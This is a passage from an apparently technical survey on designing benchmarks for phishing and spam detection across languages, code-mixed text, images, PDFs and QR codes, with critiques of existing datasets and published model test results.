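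Several regional projects have collected both spam and legitimate messages. *Spam SMS in Hindi Language* (Ponnekanty, Sahoo and colleagues) contains 3,894 messages that students gathered from their own phones and from other people. *Spam SMS in Dravidian Languages* (Elangovan and Abirami, 2023) includes Tamil typed in Latin letters. *SMS Dataset for Multi Class Classification of Ham, Spam, and Smishing*, an Azerbaijani collection, labels spam and smishing separately, which few datasets do in any language.

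There are also two new email datasets. *A Gmail-Based Phishing Detection Prototype for Nigerian Fintech Emails Using Sender Checks* (2026) describes 59,622 emails in English and Nigerian Pidgin, 30,929 of them labelled as phishing. The files and description for *A Tri-Class Multilingual Phishing Email Dataset for Low-Resource Languages Evaluation* (2026) are under embargo until 2 December 2026, so outsiders can't yet check which languages it covers or how many messages it has.

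### What cross-language tests found

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of three general-purpose language models on translated mail. The researchers took 179 emails, of which 170 were legitimate and 9 were phishing, and translated them into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. All three models raised more false alarms on the translations:

| Model and release date | False positive rate, English | Mean false positive rate, translations |
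|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3, February 2025 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did worst in Bangla, where its false positive rate was 30.6% and its precision was 14.8%, down from 66.7% in English. These rates imply that in English the model caught 8 of the 9 phishing emails and wrongly flagged 4 legitimate ones, while in Bangla it caught all 9 and wrongly flagged 52. Translation let no more attacks through, but it made the model nearly useless as a filter. With only 9 phishing emails, a single miss changes recall by 11 points, so the test gives useful evidence about false alarms but very little about missed attacks. Newer models may behave differently.

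The test also cannot separate the effect of Bangla from the effect of translation. Translated office mail may read awkwardly, and awkward wording is a common sign of phishing. One control would be to translate the emails into Bangla and back into English, then rerun the models. If these emails also caused more false alarms than the originals, translation would be at least partly responsible.

Translating messages into English can cause problems too. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scam Messages in Ghana* (Salifu and Nantogmah, 2026) cites a 2020 study of fake deposit notices in Namibia, whose classifiers were more than 96% accurate on texts in the local language but much less accurate on machine translations into English. If the classifiers were trained on the original texts, this drop was almost inevitable, because a word-frequency classifier cannot use words that were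 absent from its training data.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried SpamHunter on Weibo. Its precision fell from 95% on Twitter to 53%, and its recall from 87% to 70%. SpamHunter translates each post into English before deciding whether it reports spam, and for many Chinese posts the translation lost small but decisive parts of the meaning. These figures measure how well SpamHunter finds reports of spam, not how well a detector recognises spam itself. Still, an operator who translates all incoming mail to run an English detector on it should expect some of the same losses.

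There is little evidence on which languages can share training data for phishing detection. The closest large study, *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), trained hate speech detectors in one language and tested them in another, across 14 languages. Similarity between the two languages predicted success better than the other factors measured, including overlap in time and difference in dataset size. Phishing detectors may transfer less well, because scams also depend on the banks and payment systems people use. A benchmark that tests transfer should therefore include both related pairs, such as Hindi and Bengali, and unrelated pairs, such as Hindi and Korean.

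### Translating messages or collecting them

Translation has the great advantage of producing matched sets. If the same 500 emails exist in five languages, a difference between two scores cannot come from one language having easier scams or longer messages. When sets are collected separately, a detector might score higher on Kor-Smishing than on a Bengali set just because the Korean attacks are so long.

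But a translated attack is still written for its original audience. Of the 220 messages that Salifu and Nantogmah collected in Ghana, 18 are "fake reversals", in which a supposed agent claims to have sent mobile money to the wrong person and asks for it back. *Detection of Roman Urdu fraud/spam SMS in Pakistan Using Machine Learning* (Ayaz, Nizamani and colleagues, 2024) prints one message announcing a prize from the game show Jeeto Pakistan, and another from a woman who says she is in hospital and begs for 100 rupees of phone credit. Translating American parcel-delivery scams into Urdu would not produce messages like these.

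Translation also standardizes spelling. Pakistanis mostly text in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu in Latin letters and has no standard spelling. The messages that Ayaz and colleagues print shorten the common word *ke* to *k* and use English words freely. Machine translation into Urdu would normally produce Urdu script with standard spelling, so a detector could pass a test on translated mail but fail on the messages people in Pakistan receive.

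However, some "collected" datasets include invented messages. Ayaz and colleagues found that many of the fraud messages they received were nearly identical, so they asked volunteers to type more. The Nigerian email set includes an unknown number of invented attacks because its developers wrote about 1,000 before cleaning the data and did not keep the labels showing where each email came from. A benchmark should record whether each message was received, translated or written for the dataset. Users could then leave out the invented messages and see whether the score changes.

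Most test messages should be ones that people received. A smaller translated set is useful for comparing languages if native speakers rewrite the clumsy passages. The benchmark should report scores on the translated set separately.

### Measuring how much a message is mixed

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages within one message. *DravidianCodeMix* (2021), a dataset of social media comments in Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam mixed with English, contains several forms of it. A writer can change language between sentences, within a sentence or within a word, as when a Malayalam ending follows the English noun "comedy". The script can change with the language or stay the same.

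Measuring how much a message mixes languages requires identifying the language of each word. Most language identifiers learn from whole sentences and do this poorly. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, tested GlotLID, which covers more than 2,000 languages. On average, it gave the correct language a probability of 0.98 for a sentence but only 0.31 for a single word. It also classified "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

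An existing method called MaskLID gets around part of the problem:

1. A standard identifier picks the main language of the whole message.
2. The software checks each word separately and removes it if the main language is among the likely candidates.
3. If enough text remains, the identifier picks the main language of the remainder, and the process repeats.

The second step still depends on scores for single words, so Radoła and colleagues trained a new identifier on isolated words as well as sentences. Using this identifier, MaskLID identified exactly the right set of languages for 39% of code-switched examples and 96% of single-language ones in their development data. They then replaced the step-by-step removal with an optimisation over the whole message, which improved the results further.

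Mixed text is easier to identify when the language pair is known in advance. Nayak and Joshi (2022) released a word-level language identifier for Hindi and English in *L3Cube-HingCorpus and HingBERT*, along with 52.9 million mixed sentences from Twitter. *BnSentMix* (2024) reports that general tools performed poorly on Bengali in Latin letters, while a purpose-built pipeline recognised mixed Bengali-English text with 94.6% accuracy.

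Once each word has a tag, a common summary is the Code-Mixing Index:

CMI = 100 × (1 − words in the largest language ÷ (all words − neutral words))

Neutral words, such as names, numbers and links, belong to no language. If all the words are neutral, the index is 0 by convention. Suppose a message has 20 words, of which 3 are neutral, 12 are Hindi in Latin letters and 5 are English. The index is 100 × (1 − 12 ÷ 17), or 29.4. When there are only two languages, the index is the percentage of non-neutral words that belong to the less-used language.

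Two very different messages can have the same index. Both of these invented examples fit the counts above, with "Rahul", "SBI" (a bank) and the link as neutral words:

- **Message A:** *Rahul, aapka SBI khata aaj raat band ho jayega. Chalu rakhne ke liye dekhein LINK. This is an automated message.*
- **Message B:** *Rahul, aapka SBI account aaj raat block ho jayega. Service chalu rakhne ke liye apni details abhi update karein LINK.*

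Each one tells Rahul that his account will stop working tonight unless he follows the link. Message A is entirely Hindi apart from an English footer, so the language switches once. In message B it switches ten times. (This is unusually dense. The Hindi-English examples that Radoła and colleagues used switch 2.9 times on average.)

A filter that processes only English would detect nothing in message A except a harmless footer, but in message B it would detect "account", "block", "service", "details" and "update", which together look a lot like phishing. A detector that handles Hindi well might classify message A more easily than message B. A benchmark should therefore record where each language switch occurs, whether it falls within a sentence, and which language contains the threat and the request.

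A benchmark should also record each message's main language. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 studies on code-switching, cites evidence that foreign words in an English text tend to make language models less accurate, while English words in other languages' texts often help. An English email with 10% Hindi is therefore a different test from a Hindi email with 10% English, even though both have a code-mixing index of 10.

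### What a minimum share does

Developers building a code-switched test set need a rule for which messages count as mixed, usually a minimum share of the text in the second language. Without a minimum, a Hindi message with a single "OK" would qualify. There is no agreed minimum for spam or phishing.

*Code-mixed Sentiment and Hate-speech Prediction* (2024), which covers other kinds of text, offers a precedent for identifying mixed-language messages. It counts a text as mixed if langdetect gives more than one language a probability above 5%. The researchers chose this threshold by manually checking 50 mixed and 50 unmixed samples from each dataset. A benchmark cannot simply copy the number, because these probabilities don't measure how much of a text is in each language.

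A minimum is only as reliable as the word tags behind it. Take a message with 17 language-bearing words, all Hindi, and suppose that the identifier mistakes each word for English with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. With a minimum of 20%, the message passes if the identifier makes at least 4 mistakes, because 3 out of 17 is only 17.6%. The chance of this is

1 − Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(17, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.083

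or about 8%. Other minimums give very different results:

| Minimum share | English tags needed | Chance that an all-Hindi message passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1 | 83% |
| 10% | 2 | 52% |
| 20% | 4 | 8% |
| 30% | 6 | 0.5% |

Wrongly passing even 8% of all-Hindi messages can spoil a dataset when mixed messages are rare. If 500 of 10,000 messages are mixed and the other 9,500 are all Hindi, about 785 of the Hindi messages would pass by mistake, outnumbering the mixed ones even if all 500 of those passed. The filter would also reject some mixed messages, because one with exactly 4 English words has about an 11% chance of falling below the minimum.

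Real tagging errors are correlated. If a tool misreads one common Hindi word as English, it will repeat the error in thousands of messages, and those that use the word most will pass the minimum together. The calculation is still a useful warning against low minimums, especially for short texts. In an SMS with 8 language-bearing words, one wrong tag is 12.5% of the total.

A high minimum could exclude many naturally mixed messages. In the examples from Radoła and colleagues, the second language accounts for an average of about 22% of tagged characters in Hindi-English, 21% in Spanish-English and 30% in Turkish-German. A 20% minimum could therefore discard roughly half of the naturally mixed Hindi-English messages, and a 30% minimum would discard most of them.

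A 20% minimum is therefore defensible for a set that software selects with little human checking, but too strict for one that bilingual readers check. A sensible way to choose the minimum is to have bilingual readers tag a few hundred randomly chosen messages word by word, try several minimums on them, and count how many mixed messages each one excludes and how many single-language messages it lets in. The dataset should also keep the messages below the minimum, with their tags, so that users can apply a different minimum later.

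### Words that are hard to assign

Romanised text, which uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script, causes the most trouble. Any tool that treats Latin letters as English will mishandle it. The cleaning step in *Hybrid Machine Learning Model for Detecting Bangla Smishing Text* (2025) deletes every character outside the Bangla script, including all English and romanised Bangla and presumably the links, before the detector classifies any of the 2,287 messages. The results therefore cannot apply to people who mix Bangla script with English or romanised Bangla in their texts.

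Language identification should use the original text, without such cleaning or spelling correction. About 71% of the messages in MOZ-Smishing use only the letters of the English alphabet, probably because many people leave out Portuguese accents when they text. A tool trained on correctly accented Portuguese may do worse on these messages. When an attacker replaces a Latin letter with a similar Cyrillic one, the word should still be labeled as the language it imitates, not as Russian.

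Some words exist in both languages. In message A, *band* means "closed", and *is* is also a Hindi word, often meaning "this". One of the Roman Urdu messages from Ayaz and colleagues uses *me* to mean "in". Only the surrounding words show which language is meant, so annotators should tag words in context, not from a word list.

Tagging borrowed words requires judgement. Many Hindi speakers who do not speak English use "account" and "service" every day. If annotators tag both words as Hindi, the index of message B drops from 29.4 to 17.6 and the message fails a 20% minimum. If they tag them as neutral, the index is exactly 20. Neither choice is wrong, but all annotators have to make the same one, and their instructions should be public.

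Names, brands and links are best treated as neutral, although a link may contain readable words that matter for detection. Neutral words are left out of the count but stay in the message that the detector receives. Because practice varies, an index from one dataset is not directly comparable with an index from another. Radoła and colleagues, for example, had to reconcile datasets that differed in whether they tagged names separately.

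With three or more languages, the index loses information. A message with 10 Hindi and 7 English words has an index of 41.2, and so does one with 10 Hindi, 4 English and 3 Punjabi words. The second message may be much harder for a detector that knows no Punjabi. Publishing the word count for each language preserves this information, and users can still compute the index from the counts.

### Tests on code-switched spam and phishing

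The most direct evidence comes from the Philippines, where people often text in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. For *Machine Learning-Based Detection of SMS Phishing in the Philippine Context* (2026), Corpuz, Diaz and colleagues gathered 6,227 texts in English, Filipino and mixtures of the two. About three-quarters came from volunteers and the rest from a public set of spam and marketing messages. Ten people labelled each text, and the majority label was used. The best detector, a support vector machine using TF-IDF scores, was 99.25% accurate on a random 30% of the texts.

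It is hard to tell from this result how well the detector handles Taglish, because the result pools all the texts. A detector could reach 99% overall and still do noticeably worse on the mixed ones. The detector also used the sender as a feature, with a separate category for each of the ten most frequent senders. Some legitimate texts come from banks and phone companies under a registered name, so the detector may have learned to associate certain senders with legitimate texts and relied less on the wording. The random split allows near-copies into both the training and test sets. The study also equates its "spam" label with phishing, although the public portion of the data includes marketing.

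Results for Roman Urdu have similar limits. Ayaz and colleagues report 99.42% accuracy for a support vector machine on 978 texts, including the ones typed by volunteers. Their fraud messages contain many English words, as in *Apke bank account ki services expire ho chuki hain* ("your bank account services have expired"), but the team does not score mixed and unmixed texts separately. The earlier *Contributions to the study of bi-lingual Roman Urdu SMS spam filtering* reports 92.2% accuracy on 8,449 texts, but it covers spam in general, so the two figures are not comparable.

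There is very little public data for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The *Hinglish & English Financial Scam/Fraud Text Dataset* has 3,787 messages, but only 63 are in Hinglish, and its creator wrote all of them by hand. RevisedIndian covers Hindi and Telugu but has no category for mixed messages. Banglish, the Bengali equivalent, is rare in the Bengali datasets. Pritom and colleagues found only 14 messages in Bangla Barta that were entirely in Latin letters, and these often mixed Bengali phrases with English. There appears to be no public phishing or spam test for Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. The English and Arabic study that Pritom and colleagues list used private messages.

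Attackers may also switch languages to evade a filter. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) lists code-switching as one of three evasion methods, alongside character substitution and changes to message structure, and cites earlier work in which code-switching reduced detector performance by up to 36%. That result is a reason to test the method, but it doesn't show how detectors perform on ordinary Hinglish or Taglish, because an attacker who swaps words to confuse a model produces different text from someone who grew up mixing two languages.

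Software that generates mixed-language text can also produce unnatural results. In *Small Wins Big* (2026), a study of sarcasm, researchers translated English headlines into Hinglish and rated the results by hand. They rejected several, including one that added only two short Hindi words to almost unchanged English. Sheth and colleagues report that people found only 60–65% of synthetic code-switched text acceptable. If a benchmark used such text only for its attacks, a detector could score well by flagging bad Hinglish instead of recognizing spam or phishing.

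No public test appears to give separate recall and false positive rates for real code-switched phishing in any of these language pairs. Developers could build one with existing methods by collecting phishing and legitimate messages from the same users, labeling each word's language, and scoring single-language and mixed messages separately at the same threshold.

### Quotas or natural frequencies

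Developers also have to decide how many messages to include from each language. They can match the proportions in real traffic. The overall score then estimates how many mistakes a particular operator would see, and developers don't have to invent messages to fill gaps. But languages with few messages barely affect the score. Suppose 95% of attacks are in English and 5% are in Hinglish, and a detector catches 98% of the English attacks and 60% of the Hinglish ones. Its overall recall is 96.1%, even though it misses 40% of the attacks in Hinglish.

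The alternative is a quota, such as an equal number of attacks in each language. The same detector would then have an overall recall of 79%, which makes its weakness obvious, and there would be enough Hinglish attacks to study it. But the 79% figure would not apply to any operator's actual traffic, and the choice of quota could change which of two detectors ranks first. Developers who cannot collect enough messages to fill a quota may also be tempted to translate or write them, which brings back all the problems of invented text. Even "natural" frequencies depend on whose mail the developers could get. SpamDam's mixture of languages, for example, reflects who complains about spam on Twitter and Weibo.

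The case for quotas is stronger, provided the benchmark publishes a score for each language. An operator can weight those scores to get an overall figure, but nine Hinglish attacks are too few to give a reliable Hinglish score. If 30% of the attacks an operator receives are in Hinglish, the detector above would have a recall of 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60%, or 86.6%. The false positive rate needs different weights, based on the languages of the operator's legitimate mail.

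Language quotas must apply to malicious and legitimate messages separately. In the Hinglish and English scam dataset, 35 of the 63 Hinglish messages are scams (56%), compared with roughly 700 of the 3,700 English ones (19%). Keeping the share of malicious messages equal across languages prevents a detector from scoring better by treating Hindi words as a sign of fraud.

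## Text in images, PDFs and QR codes

Word scores and language tags only work on text that software can read. Attackers often put the important words in an image or an attached PDF, and sometimes put the link in a QR code. Optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from images, can recover many of these words, but its mistakes affect a detector's score.

### One email from raw file to landing page

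In an invented example, an email has the subject "Updated payroll form" and the body "Hi Dana, please see attached." The attachment is a one-page PDF with a company logo, a request to confirm bank details by Friday, and a QR code that leads to a fake sign-in page. A detector that uses only the subject and body gets eight harmless words as input.

A corpus should first store the original file, byte for byte, because developers can extract the text again with better software but cannot rebuild the file from the text. Extraction can go wrong even without images. For example, the plain-text and HTML versions of an email's body can differ. Mail programs normally display the HTML, so Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analysed that version where there was one. A corpus that keeps only the plain text may test detectors on words that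 no recipient saw. Attachments can also contain further messages. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes a June campaign in which each email carried a second email as an attachment, along with a calendar invitation. Software that unpacks only the outer email would miss the contents of the attached one.

Keeping the original bytes makes it harder to remove personal details. Microsoft found that every attachment in a February 2026 campaign of more than 1.2 million messages had the recipient's address in its file name. The address was encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, so a search for the address itself would not find it. Redaction can also invalidate the cryptographic signature that many mail servers add to a message, so developers should check the signature before redacting and record the result.

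Second, the dataset should store a screenshot of the email and of each attached page as the recipient would see them. It should also record the mail program and the window width, because both affect the appearance. Some images are missing from the email file because the mail program downloads them when the recipient opens the message. Developers have to save copies of these images early, before the server goes offline. Downloading an image can also alert the sender. In another June campaign, each message contained a one-pixel image with a unique identifier, which let the attacker see who had opened the message.

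A screenshot also shows which words were visible. Park and colleagues give the example of a button that reads "Download SSA Document" on screen but has the digits 33191 hidden between the letters in its HTML. They removed text hidden by two common HTML and CSS settings, but this filter would have missed white letters on a white background, which would be invisible in a screenshot.

For text inside images, the dataset needs a transcript that a person has checked against the image. The transcript should keep the original spelling and reading order, and mark any illegible text. Some PDFs contain text that software can extract directly, while others contain only a picture of a page. A PDF can also have a hidden text layer that differs from the visible page, so extracting the text doesn't replace looking at the page.

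For a QR code, the dataset should store the exact decoded content, the position of the code and the name and version of the decoder. The content may not be a web address, since QR codes can also hold Wi-Fi passwords and payment details. A decoder may fail on a code that a phone can still scan, such as one with low contrast or a logo in the middle. If developers discard every code that their software cannot decode, they remove the hardest cases from the test. Before discarding a code, they should try to scan it with a phone and record whether that worked.

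For the last stage, the landing page, the dataset needs every redirect, the final address, the HTML, a screenshot, and the times when the email arrived and the page was captured. The choice of browser matters because people scan QR codes with their phones, and an attacker may use cloaking to show the fake page only to phones. The Hacettepe University page collection has a screenshot of every page at 1280 × 960 pixels, which is a desktop shape. A quishing benchmark would also need captures from a mobile browser.

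In a March 2026 campaign of more than 1.5 million messages, an attached HTML file opened a page that screened visitors. Those who passed had to complete a CAPTCHA before reaching the fake sign-in form. If a capture of these pages stops before the form, the dataset should keep it and label it as incomplete. The email is still phishing, but the incomplete capture is not a fair test of a detector that examines landing pages.

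### Why OCR output is not enough

If benchmark builders run OCR once, save the text and delete the images, the benchmark cannot measure how well a detector reads text in images. They may do this because text takes less space and is easier to search for personal details.

Suppose that 1,000 phishing emails have their request only in an image. Detector A reads 900 of the images correctly and detector B reads 600. Both then use the same text classifier, which catches 95% of the messages that reach it intact and 20% of those that arrive garbled. The dataset's developers have their own OCR software, which reads 800 correctly. Recall depends on what they supply:

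| Input from the dataset | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original images | 87.5% | 65% |
| Developers' OCR output | 80% | 80% |
| Checked transcripts | 95% | 95% |

On the developers' OCR output, both detectors get the same score, which is lower than A would get in use and much higher than B would. Testing only on transcripts also hides the difference and overstates both detectors' performance. When the dataset has images and transcripts, a tester can run each detector on both and subtract the image score from the transcript score to measure the effect of reading errors. These errors lower A's score by 7.5 points and B's by 30, so B's developers should improve their OCR before the classifier.

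The same comparison works for language models that accept images directly, without a separate OCR stage. If such a model catches an attack in the transcript but misses it in the picture, it probably failed to read the picture properly. If it misses the attack in both, reading the picture better would not have helped.

Some OCR errors also matter more than others. A phone number with one wrong digit won't match its entry in a list of known scams, whereas a wrong letter in a long paragraph rarely matters. A benchmark should therefore score OCR accuracy on phone numbers and web addresses separately from accuracy on ordinary words.

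### How often the request is outside the text

Park and colleagues provide the best figures on how much phishing content text-only detectors miss. They collected 3,792,557 phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 through the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition whose members report attacks. Removing exact duplicates and incomplete messages left 2,898,398. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to classify each message's theme, the action it requested and the organisation it impersonated. They classified PDFs and images with substantial content in the same way, and searched calendar files for phone numbers and links.

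To check the model, two researchers labelled a random sample of 1,000 emails by hand. The model's F1 score was 0.990 for the requested action in message text. In separate samples it scored 0.975 for images and 0.989 for PDFs. The researchers kept only the email labels on which both people agreed after discussion, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. Even so, errors of a few percent would not change the main results:

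| Attachment | Emails | Share of all emails | Emails with no request in the text | Attachment fills the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Images | 188,821 | 6.5% | 82,137 | 55.5% |
| PDFs | 138,992 | 4.8% | about 113,300 | 96.9% |
| Calendar invitations | 56,831 | 2.0% | 1,370 | 94.7% |

For images and PDFs, the last column is the share of those emails whose attachment contains the missing request. For calendar invitations, it is the share whose file contains a phone number or web address.

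About four in five emails with a PDF have no request in their text. The request is almost always in the PDF instead. Some of these emails have only the recipient's name in the body, under a subject line about a double charge. Images are more often decoration in an email whose text already contains the request, such as a logo, a banner or a photograph of the supposed sender of a romance scam. Most of the other images are pictures of documents. Of the 79,559 images that show a document or letter, 76.3% contain a request to phone or text someone.

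Calendar invitations mostly repeat the email's content. When an invitation contains a phone number, that number is also in the message text 97.8% of the time, so a text-only detector has the evidence it needs. But almost two-thirds of the invitations set an alarm, usually for ten minutes before the supposed event, so the scammer's number can reappear after the recipient has forgotten the email.

In roughly 5% of all the emails, the request is missing from the text and appears in an image or PDF instead. A detector that ignores attachments could miss all of these and still have a respectable 95% recall. It would have almost no defence against fake invoices in PDFs, and an attacker who noticed this could send only those.

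The PDFs also have little variety. Almost 65% combine an invoice, a phone number or similar offline contact, and a company's name. PayPal accounts for 52% of the PDFs that impersonate companies, so a detector trained on these files could learn to label any PDF from PayPal as phishing. Memorising the phone numbers would not help it much, because there are 44,344 of them and the ten most common appear in only 10.7% of the PDFs that have a number.

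Several features of the study limit how far its percentages apply elsewhere. The corpus contains only emails that people reported, and some campaigns appear many times because the researchers removed only exact copies. The study covers only images included in the email itself, so the 6.5% figure excludes those loaded from a server. It also defines phishing broadly, and the most common theme is product promotion, at 21.3%. The corpus can't be used directly as a benchmark because it has no legitimate mail and its owners have not released it. Developers can use the study mainly to decide which kinds of attachment they need.

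### How common QR codes are

GPT-5.1 labelled 1,288 of the 272,124 images in the same study, or about 0.5%, as QR codes. This label was for pictures whose central element is a QR code or barcode. Each image received only one label, so a picture of a letter with a QR code in the corner would normally count as a document. The researchers classified PDFs by theme, request and impersonated organisation, but did not count the codes inside them. They did not examine Word files.

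Most QR codes in phishing emails are in those uncounted places. According to Microsoft's report on the first quarter of 2026, 70% of QR code attacks in March used a PDF, 24% used a Word file, and only 5% had the code in the body of the email. The 1,288 images therefore cannot be used to estimate how common quishing is.

The same report calls QR codes the fastest-growing method of attack that quarter, with a rise of 146% from January to March. The share of all email phishing remained tiny, as dividing Microsoft's monthly figures shows:

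| Month in 2026 | QR code attacks | All email phishing threats | QR share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 7.6 million | 2.9 billion | 0.26% |
| March | 18.7 million | 2.6 billion | 0.72% |
| April | 17.4 million | 2.7 billion | 0.64% |
| June | 8.3 million | 2.4 billion | 0.35% |

Microsoft detected almost two and a half times as many QR-code phishing emails in March as in January, but more than 99% of the phishing emails it detected in March had no QR code. A random test set of 10,000 phishing emails would contain about 26 with QR codes at the January rate and 72 at the March rate. A detector that missed all 72 would lose only 0.7 percentage points of recall.

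The two sources agree more closely than they first appear to. Codes in email bodies made up about 0.04% of Microsoft's phishing threats in March, a peak, and the 1,288 images equal about 0.04% of the emails that Park and colleagues studied. The model would probably have classified a request in a PDF to scan a code as a request to visit a web address. It put 8,320 PDFs in that category, and even if all of them used QR codes, they would add only about 0.3% of the emails.

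By June, attacks had fallen back almost to the January level. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that QR code phishing declined further in the third quarter. Email phishing as a whole rose sharply in the same period and was 41% higher in September than in August, according to THE Journal's *Phishing Threats Totaled 7.3 Billion in Q3 2026* (2026). Microsoft can count only what it detects, so part of any rise or fall may come from changes in its scanning.

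A benchmark should therefore have a separate set of QR code attacks with its own score, as it should for a rare language. The set should include Word files as well as PDFs, because attackers switch between the two. Word files carried 24% of these attacks in March and 40% in June, while QR codes in email bodies almost disappeared.

### How a QR code gives away the length of an address

A QR code is a grid of black and white squares. Large squares in three of the corners help a phone find the code, and most of the rest holds data and error correction. The error correction lets the phone recover the content if part of the code is dirty or damaged. It has four levels, and higher levels tolerate more damage but leave less room for data.

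The grid comes in 40 sizes, called versions, and each one adds four squares per side. At the lowest error correction, the first four have room for these addresses:

| Version | Squares per side | Longest address |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 21 | 17 bytes |
| 2 | 25 | 32 bytes |
| 3 | 29 | 53 bytes |
| 4 | 33 | 78 bytes |

In a QR code, an ordinary character in a web address takes one byte. Most software chooses the smallest version of the code that fits the address, so a longer address tends to produce a finer grid. An image classifier can measure the grid size without decoding the QR code. If phishing addresses in the training data are longer or shorter than legitimate ones, the classifier can score well from that difference alone.

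In the PhreshPhish collection, the median phishing address (39 characters) would need a version 3 QR code, and the median legitimate address (55 characters) would need version 4, which has a finer grid. A classifier trained on codes made from these addresses could learn to associate a coarser grid with phishing, while one trained on codes made from a homepage-based dataset could learn the opposite.

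Even if all the QR codes are forced into one version, a classifier could still estimate the length of the address, because a short address in a large grid leaves a lot of filler. The data in a code starts with a few bits for the type of content, followed by the number of characters and the address itself. Filler in a fixed repeating pattern takes up any remaining space. The software then inverts some of the squares according to one of eight masks, which disguises the filler but does not remove its regularity. The only complete control is to compare phishing and legitimate addresses of the same length, encoded with the same settings.

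Attackers can also easily change the grid by lengthening an address with a meaningless parameter, shortening it with a redirect or raising the error correction level. Writing the whole address in capitals lets the software use a more compact encoding, in which version 2 has room for 47 characters. The 39-character address would then fit a smaller grid and could still lead to the same page, because domain names are not case-sensitive and the attacker controls how the server treats the rest of the address.

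Several studies classify QR codes by their pattern. *Detecting Quishing Attacks with Machine Learning Techniques Through QR Code Analysis* (Trad and Chehab, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.9106 without decoding the codes. (AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random phishing item above a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is guessing.) It also reports that a code's structure correlates strongly with phishing risk. For *QRïS*, Akram, Sood and Ul Hassan (2025) generated 400,000 codes from public lists of web addresses and extracted 24 structural features from each.

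Address length could account for much of the success of such methods. A simple check is to rank the same codes by address length alone. If that gives an AUC of 0.89, for example, the pattern classifier has added very little. A second check is to calculate the AUC separately for each address length. If the classifier depends on length, its AUC should then drop to about 0.5.

A more basic objection is that the address and the settings determine every square in a plain software-generated code, so the picture contains no evidence about the destination that the decoded address lacks. Trad and Chehab argue that extracting the address may expose users to malicious content, but decoding only produces text, and nothing contacts the attacker's server until someone opens the address. Pattern analysis is more useful for codes that a decoder cannot read, and a benchmark could test it on those.

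### What two image datasets contain

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC-Trap4Phish 2025 Dataset* (2025) is the largest public collection of this kind, with about 430,000 benign and 575,000 malicious QR codes. Its developers generated one code for each address in lists of benign and malicious web addresses, rather than collecting codes from emails. They then tested image classifiers on the codes and language models on the decoded addresses.

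The dataset page describes the image classifiers as capturing "spatial and structural distortions in QR-patterns", but freshly generated codes have no distortions such as blur, glare or creases. Unless the developers used different settings for the two classes, any difference between the patterns must come from the addresses, including their length. Users would need the QR version, error correction level and image size to rule out the shortcut, but the page does not list them.

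Another oddity is that the address list's stated total, 1,048,576, is exactly the maximum number of rows in an Excel worksheet. (The two classes add up to 1,048,574.) The original list was probably longer and was cut off when someone opened or saved it in a spreadsheet. If the list was sorted by source or date, the missing addresses are not a random selection.

CIC-Trap4Phish also includes 20,000 PDFs, half of them malicious, but the malicious ones pose a different threat from the fake invoices. The malicious files contain features such as JavaScript, obfuscated data and embedded links, and the detectors use the file's structure to find them. A fake PayPal invoice with a phone number needs none of these features. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch the PDFs that dominate the reports to the Anti-Phishing Working Group.

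AdapT-Bench, which Zhou (2025), in *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?*, introduced, tests general-purpose language models on phishing aimed at academics. Zhou invented 1,000 scholars and used Kimi K2, a language model from July 2025, to write emails to them. The benchmark adds 200 image-based attacks, but the paper does not explain how Zhou made them. Five models classified the images, with the question once in English and once in Chinese:

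| Model and release date | Text attacks, English question | Image attacks, English question | Image attacks, Chinese question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.2% | 42.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 28.5% | 75.6% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 99.0% | 85.6% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | 48.0% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 51.2% | 72.7% | 66.2% |

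Four of the five models were more accurate on images than on text. The paper does not present the two sets as the same messages in two forms, and the image attacks may have been cruder, so this result does not show that pictures make phishing easier to detect. The effect of the question's language is more convincing, since accuracy on the images fell by 6.5 to 10.4 points in all five models when the question was in Chinese.

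In the main text results, accuracy and the rate of missed attacks always add up to 100%, so the test sets appear to contain no legitimate messages. A model that labelled every email fraudulent would score 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 99% on text may therefore reflect an ability to tell fraudulent messages from legitimate ones or a tendency to label any message fraudulent, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

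The image scores also do not fit the stated sample size. With 200 images, each one counts for half a percentage point, so every score should end in .0 or .5, but nine of the ten do not. These scores could be averages over repeated runs, but Zhou does not mention any. The safest use of these results is as a reason to repeat the test on newer models, with legitimate images and a text version of every attack.

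### Detectors that compare pages by appearance

When an image leads to a web page, a brand-matching detector can compare that page with the genuine one. Ji, Lee and colleagues ran several such detectors on about 450,000 real phishing pages for *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-Based Phishing Detection Models* (USENIX Security, 2025). Some detectors that had scored well on small, curated test sets did much worse on these pages. Removing the logo was one successful way to evade detection, because it left the detector with nothing to match. The researchers also altered logos with visible edits and subtle pixel changes, and found weaknesses in several detectors.

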